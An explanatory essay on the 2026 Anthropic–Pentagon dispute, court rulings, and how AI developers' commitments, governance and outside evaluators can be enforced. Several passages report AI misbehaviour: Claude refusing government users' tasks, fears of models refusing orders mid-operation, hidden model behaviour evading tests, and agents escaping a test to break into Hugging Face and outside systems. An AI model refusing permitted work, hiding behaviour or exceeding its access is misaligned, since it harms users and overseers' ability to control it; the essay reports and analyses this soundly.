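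These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. If the Pentagon had broken the agreement, the company would probably have learned of it from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

In autumn 2025, while discussing a wider deployment with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways existing law had not anticipated. The company offered to help the military move to another supplier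 if they could not agree.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The raid of 3 January, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, also caused friction. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record describe Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael later cited the episode as a reason to doubt the company. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use. The record does not show exactly what an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir.

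Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats seemed inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

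Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump announced the government-wide ban the following afternoon, before the deadline, and called Anthropic "an out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", though the military itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

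Hegseth signed the formal determinations afterwards, on 3 March, under two laws. He relied on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

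### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement allows use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it kept the same two red lines as Anthropic. The published wording bars the system from independently directing weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept control of the safety software around its models and ran them in the cloud, where it could see more than a supplier that hands a model over.

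In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had just taken his customer. Still, the Pentagon can weaken the weapons clause by changing the policy that defines it. The surveillance clause is firmer, although the word "intentional" leaves room for data that officials say they gathered by accident. OpenAI's technical control may prove more useful than either clause, because Anthropic had no way to detect a breach.

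Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard before the deadline. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (by then xAI's owner) and others on classified networks for lawful operational purposes. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic. So did former military leaders, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic moral theologians.

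### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress sends challenges under one of the laws straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 (No. 26-1049) |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by | Judge Lin | Judges Katsas and Rao, with Judge Henderson dissenting |
| Measures | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott, designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
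| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on nearly all claims | The designation stands |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation violated Section 3252, the 2011 law Hegseth had invoked. That law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.

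Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government's lawyers produced no evidence that it could. Anthropic cannot access or change a model once it is deployed, and the military tests each new version before using it. The lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. They conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the only difference was the government's distrust of the company. They also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban.

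The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion under a newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic, quotes the dictionary meanings on which the majority relied. "Manipulate" can mean to control skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. On that reading, Anthropic's motives are irrelevant because the statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

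Judge Katsas accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions and did not find that it had a remote switch. But he reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He also mentioned that Claude had refused tasks from government users. One well-documented case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is weak support for a military exclusion, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Lin found no sign that it was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

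Katsas also rejected the free speech claim, because he thought the Pentagon had acted over the contract term, not Anthropic's support for regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum fits that account, since he had offered to drop his threats if the company signed. The public announcements fit Lin's account better, because they attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology and extended to agencies and private businesses with no connection to warfare. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Katsas was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

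Judge Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that "manipulate" covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears next to "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law was not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's terms and being designated a national security threat.

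The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "adversary". But a reading that ignores motive is too broad. Almost every software company forbids some uses of its product, so almost any of them could become a supply chain risk if the Secretary objected to its licence terms. The statute does require the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the majority left that requirement with little force by letting Hegseth make what it called "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude.

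The history of the 2018 law also supports Henderson. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress had different threats in mind. The law's only earlier public use was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with Russian ties, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

The majority's decision also reflected a serious concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A commander cannot plan around software that might refuse an order for reasons nobody predicted. The experiments on hidden behaviour in models also suggest that the military's tests could miss deliberate tampering. But these are reasons for the Pentagon to be careful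 with every developer's models, including the ones it bought instead.

Together the rulings leave Anthropic shut out of the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for the Pentagon. An aircraft manufacturer can still use Claude for its commercial business, and civilian agencies can still buy it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal against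 Lin's decision as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had refused a military customer the year before with much less trouble. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It investigated again after the new reports, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

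Microsoft could turn off the services itself because it hosted the data, whereas Anthropic had handed over a model that it could neither monitor nor withdraw. Even so, Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists. It had promised customers not to read their files, so its investigators worked from business records.

Microsoft's refusal had a limited effect. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first report, well before the announcement. Microsoft also continued its other work for the Israeli military. The refusal made the surveillance less convenient and more embarrassing, but nothing suggests that it stopped the surveillance. Similarly, when Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over the work.

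Israel had few ways of punishing Microsoft, and Microsoft could easily afford to lose one unit's business. Anthropic, however, refused its own government, which can ban it from federal work and frighten its other customers. A developer is therefore least free to refuse its own government, which is also the state best placed to misuse the developer's systems against people in its own country.

The companies also set different limits. Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere, while Anthropic's limit protected only Americans. If Unit 8200 had been an American agency using Claude Gov to listen to Palestinians, Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance would not have applied.

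### May a company refuse?

The case for refusal starts with complicity, since someone who knowingly supplies the means for a wrong shares responsibility for it. The Pentagon could reply that it planned no such wrong. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either prohibited use. If that was true, Anthropic was in little danger of complicity, but the Pentagon would also have given up very little by accepting the restrictions. A supplier cannot be expected to rely on officials' current intentions when those officials insist on keeping the right to change them.

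The next premise is that the uses are wrong. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic's objection was mainly about reliability, so better models could remove it. The military might fairly say that it is the better judge of whether a weapon is ready, but the manufacturer knows a good deal about how its product fails. A parachute maker who thinks its parachutes will not open at a certain height should not sell them for jumps from that height. The objection to mass surveillance is moral and would remain even if Claude never made a mistake.

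This also depends on a company being free to say no. Hardly anyone denies that a company may refuse outright to sell to the government. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He objects to a supplier that sells a critical system and then "reserves control over lawful military uses". But the Pentagon had known the conditions for two years, so it does not have the grievance of a customer who discovers them in the middle of a war.

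The case against Anthropic begins with the premise that an elected government should decide how to fight, within the law. That is hard to dispute, and Amodei said as much in his refusal. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit as writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. The premise is weaker for domestic surveillance, because the government might watch the same voters who are supposed to control it, and because the law has not caught up with the technology.

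The argument also depends on a licence restriction limiting what the government can do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seizing "veto power" over the military, but three days earlier he had told the company that many other vendors were available. A refusal is a veto only when nobody else can supply the product. That could happen if the three American companies that make the strongest models all adopted the same condition. In February 2026, however, OpenAI took Anthropic's place the same day.

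The critics' last premise, that nobody elected the company, is correct. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russia's fleet. Musk and Amodei were both deciding what a military could do with their product, though some people who admire Anthropic's refusal deplore Musk's. Neither man had to answer to the people affected, and an executive with worse judgment than Amodei's would have the same freedom.

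These premises justify the Pentagon in buying from someone else and in demanding to know exactly how a product will behave, but not in trying to cut a company off from customers who have nothing to do with the military. Suppliers' ability to refuse is also one check on a government's power, and a government that can ruin any supplier for refusing has removed it.

Neither side's victory would protect the people a surveillance system might monitor. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) and the Cato Institute in a brief supporting Anthropic, but it has also argued that privacy should not depend on the decisions of a few powerful people in companies and government. Protection that rests only on Anthropic's contract lasts only while Anthropic is willing and able to offer it, and it ended the evening the Pentagon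 changed suppliers.

Civilian AI laws offer little help. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts military uses. For Americans, the most direct remedy would be for Congress to require any agency to get a warrant before buying their location data or searching a purchased database for them. That rule would apply whichever company supplied the model, and neither a developer nor the Pentagon could waive it by contract.

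## What makes a constraint enforceable, and whether developers can bind themselves

A constraint is enforceable if someone independent can detect a breach and impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from it. Better wording would not have saved Anthropic's contractual ban on domestic surveillance, because the company could not detect a breach and the military could change suppliers. Developers have written many of the existing limits on AI themselves, so it matters whether a company can impose an enforceable constraint on itself.

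### Five conditions

A constraint is enforceable if it meets five conditions:

1. The rule is clear enough for people to recognise a breach. A ban on releasing a model before an outside laboratory has tested it is clear enough, but a promise to develop AI responsibly is not.
2. Someone whom the constrained party does not control can detect a breach.
3. An enforcer has the power to act and is willing to use it.
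4. The penalty outweighs the gain.
5. The constrained party has no easy escape, such as moving abroad, switching to a substitute or rewriting the rule.

If one condition isn't met, the others can be useless. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the US Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had rules, access to the bank's books and legal power over it, but they were slow to use that power.

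The economist Gary Becker gave the comparison of penalty and gain its standard form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If p is the probability that a breach leads to punishment, F the penalty and G the gain, breaking the rule does not pay when

p × F > G

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $200 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model two months early. If the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter the developer. If on-site inspectors raise that chance to 80 per cent, a penalty above $250 million is enough.

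The penalty can include lost customers and resignations as well as fines. The gain is harder to estimate. A developer that believes a two-month lead will decide who dominates the market may value that lead at tens of billions of dollars, more than any fine a court is likely to impose. The formula also assumes that the enforcer can still act after the breach. People plotting a coup have little reason to fear a court they expect to control, so a constraint has to stop them beforehand, for instance by denying them access to the model or the chips.

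### Credible commitment

A promise is credible if the person who makes it could not profitably break it later. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can therefore gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight believable, because it can no longer retreat. A developer could similarly deposit a large sum with a trustee, who would give the money away if the company released an untested model.

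The best-known historical example is English royal debt. Charles II stopped repaying his bankers in 1672, and nobody could make him pay. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the revolution of 1688 solved this problem by giving Parliament control over taxes and making judges more independent. A king who cheated his lenders now risked losing his revenue. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and over the following decades the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent to 3. Some later historians note that rates fell slowly and doubt that the constitutional changes were the only cause. Still, the case illustrates how a ruler can borrow more when others can punish a default.

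Someone then has to watch Parliament. Any enforcer can take bribes or lose interest, and a second enforcer appointed to watch the first would need watching too. In the *Federalist* (1788), James Madison proposed that the branches of government check each other, with no final guard above them. Likewise, a developer's overseers don't have to be incorruptible, provided that several of them can each penalize the company and at least some of them don't depend on it.

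Even a well-meaning developer needs overseers, because its incentives can conflict with doing right. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), delivered at the encyclical's launch, Olah acknowledges that this conflict can arise at every frontier lab, including his own. He says the need to make money, the wish to keep up in research, rivalry between states, and pride and ambition will always influence the people in the labs, however sincere they are.

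Olah asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". Critics can detect a breach and embarrass the company, but he did not ask for anyone to have the power to stop the breach.

### Safety frameworks and pledges

In a safety framework, a developer lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it intends to have before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed within a year. Outsiders can compare a framework with what the developer does, but the developer usually runs the tests, judges the results and can change the thresholds.

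Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it could not demonstrate adequate safety measures before a model crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this commitment with public goals that the company describes as ambitious but non-binding, according to Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

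That argument is serious because, if Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals might build the dangerous model anyway, and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. But a commitment that holds only while rivals do the same gives the public little protection in a race, when it is most needed. The Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, quoted by Sofi, concluded that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push for stronger regulation, and found that the company had done less of this than its logic required.

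The new policy does add regular risk reports, outside review in high-risk cases, whistleblower protections and a safety roadmap on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself. These make missed goals easier to notice, but the main penalty for missing one is still embarrassment.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, reserving the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly, but it would decide for itself whether the change met the other condition, that it not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

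In February 2025 Google simply deleted its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, after the protests over Project Maven. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Fifteen months later the Pentagon agreed to use AI from Google and other companies on classified networks.

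The weapons pledge was fairly clear and lasted more than six years, but Google could drop it without owing anyone anything. A commentator for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, writes that AI companies' voluntary ethics frameworks have "tended to bend with political winds". Anthropic, however, kept its two restrictions when the Pentagon threatened it, despite a cost it estimated in the billions, but nobody could have forced it to keep them.

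### Who can overrule the chief executive

A company can make its promises harder to break by giving someone else power over its board. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh profit against a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for neglecting this duty. Each company has therefore added another overseer.

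| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Who chooses its members | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | The Foundation's own board |
| Power over the company's board | Elects and can remove four of seven directors | Appoints and can remove the directors |
| Power over models | Advice, and the directors it elects | A safety committee can halt a release |
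| Outside check on the overseer | A supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust | State attorneys general |

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust holds a special class of stock with the right to elect directors. The arrangement keeps the trustees from having a financial interest in the company. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board in 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority.

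That majority was gone by October, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). The trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and shareholders had chosen the other three, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would decide the vote if the board split along these lines.

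A supermajority of stockholders may also be able to amend the trust without the trustees' consent, under a "failsafe" described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required supermajority grows over time, but outsiders don't know its current size because the trust agreement is not public. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike.

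Selling shares to the public would change the balance at Anthropic again. The company filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, with five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale, as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A single special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, while the trust would still elect most of the board (Popular AI, in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). If the special share counts in votes on the trust, no supermajority could form without the founders. That would protect the trust from impatient investors, but it would also make the trust's survival depend on the founders, who are among the people it exists to restrain.

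OpenAI's overseer has more formal power. Under the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation controls the company's board although it owns only about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated safety conditions before allowing the restructuring, so public officials have some say in whether OpenAI keeps those conditions. However, almost all the Foundation's directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board when the structure took effect, so they would have been responsible for disciplining a board they belonged to.

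An earlier OpenAI board had the formal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The nonprofit's directors dismissed him on 17 November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal put at risk. Five days later, Altman was on his way back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Upholding the dismissal risked destroying the company the board was supposed to govern.

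### Rules trained into the model

Anthropic has also tried to build a limit into Claude. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which describes Claude's intended values and behaviour and which Anthropic uses in training. One of the constitution's absolute rules forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme societal, military or economic control.

Anthropic wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that a plotter like Kapp needs, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the person gaining it is using a fair process, can be held to account by elections or courts, and acts openly.

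This could be a useful limit on customers, who cannot retrain the model. It is a weaker limit on Anthropic, which writes the constitution, trains Claude on it and can change both. The constitution also covers only general-access models, so an internal or specialised version may follow different rules.

Claude is also limited in how far it can restrain its own developer, because Anthropic gives priority to human oversight. Claude may refuse to take part in something, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist retraining. If plotters at Anthropic took over the training process, a Claude that followed the constitution perfectly would refuse to help them, but it would not fight their efforts to produce a more obedient successor. Anthropic's choice is defensible, because a model with poor judgement would be dangerous if it resisted retraining whenever it distrusted its developer, but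 it means that people have to watch the training.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI soon afterwards, after details emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

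Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their terms (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026; *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

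| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Material in agreed sensitive categories; Anthropic decides what falls into them | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether they mattered to the findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with limited access | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and other limits affected its conclusions |
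| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Inside access has already revealed what outsiders could not have known. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put AI's speed-up of the company's research at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

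Outside review has also made Anthropic revise its claims. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected a corrected public version. Both cases concerned what Anthropic wrote about risk, and neither tested whether an evaluator could make the company delay a model it wanted to use.

The restrictions on publication are strictest for the models that outsiders know least about. Transluce will examine at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models but cannot publish the results. The complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release, but the public may never find out if the committee ignores them.

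Conversations with staff are also sensitive, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over how they handled sensitive information. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

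Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce likewise describes its own pilot as not comparable to employee-like access.

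It is also hard for an evaluator to stay independent when the company it evaluates provides the money. Anthropic lists financial independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, but its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay for the work directly but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

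A study of pollution audits provides good evidence that it matters who pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tried a different system at randomly selected factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors falsely reported compliance about 80 per cent less often, and the factories reduced their pollution.

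AI evaluation could copy the common fund and the random assignment, but repeating the measurements would be harder. EconoTimes reports that, according to Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights. She also warns that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results difficult to compare.

Even an evaluator that takes no payment depends on the company for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies shaped its process and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, pointing to METR's small staff and its employees' social ties to people at AI companies. Such ties might disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.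 Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

This last objection is the most serious. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and Anthropic could dismiss METR. If it did, METR could tell the public, and customers and legislators would want to know why, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep METR. That reason is a weak protection if Anthropic would lose more by letting METR stay, for instance because a report was about to show that its most profitable model was unsafe.

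Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. A developer that only publishes the findings still decides for itself whether to act on them. It could instead agree in advance that certain findings would automatically delay a release, and let an outside body decide whether the evaluators had made those findings.

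### From voluntary practice to law

Supporters of voluntary limits can reply that this asks too much of such limits too early, because a promise that nobody can enforce may still become an industry norm and then a law. Altman matched Amodei's promise within days, which suggests that a leading company can put pressure on its rivals, though OpenAI has so far delivered less than Altman promised.

Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice, and within a few years legislators have made part of it compulsory. California's SB 53 and parts of the EU's AI Act now require frontier developers to publish risk frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027. But developers still write much of what the frameworks contain. Sofi notes that none of these laws specifically covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical weapons, and that the Organisation for the Prohibition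 of Chemical Weapons cannot compel a company to submit its tests for review.

Voluntary limits can also delay a law. In 1998, European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target by more than ten grams, and in 2009 the European Union adopted binding limits with a charge for each gram above them. Legislators gained an agreed measure and clear proof of failure from the promise, but the industry went ten years without a penalty.

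The carmakers' promise was easy to turn into law because anyone with the right equipment could measure emissions. Embedded evaluation has no such common measure yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The company aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Governments could add the most by giving evaluators a legal right to enter and stay, which no developer can credibly grant against itself.

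## Laws and licences: when a state constrains developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a legal right to inspect frontier models, and no developer can revoke it. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published safety rules. In June, the US government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days. These powers go well beyond anything the developers have promised. But a government that can block sales of a model may also be able to seize it for its own use.

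### What the EU requires

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Claude, GPT and Gemini count as general-purpose models because they can perform many tasks. Their developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

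Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses, and to assess and reduce EU-wide risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model and its hardware secure. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). This delay matters little at the frontier because developers replace their best models so often.

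The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office's powers escalate. The office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and finally order the developer to fix a problem or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also accept a developer's safety commitments and make them legally binding.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for a model's weights, its source code and the systems that host it, up to everything an employee can see. Inspectors can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what they looked at. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers in the previous 12 months. METR's staff at Anthropic have similar access, but only for as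 long as Anthropic allows it.

### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office has very few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30.

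Two incidents from the summer are harder cases. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, from Euronews). By November the Commission was also asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

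Citing a Bloomberg report, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies.

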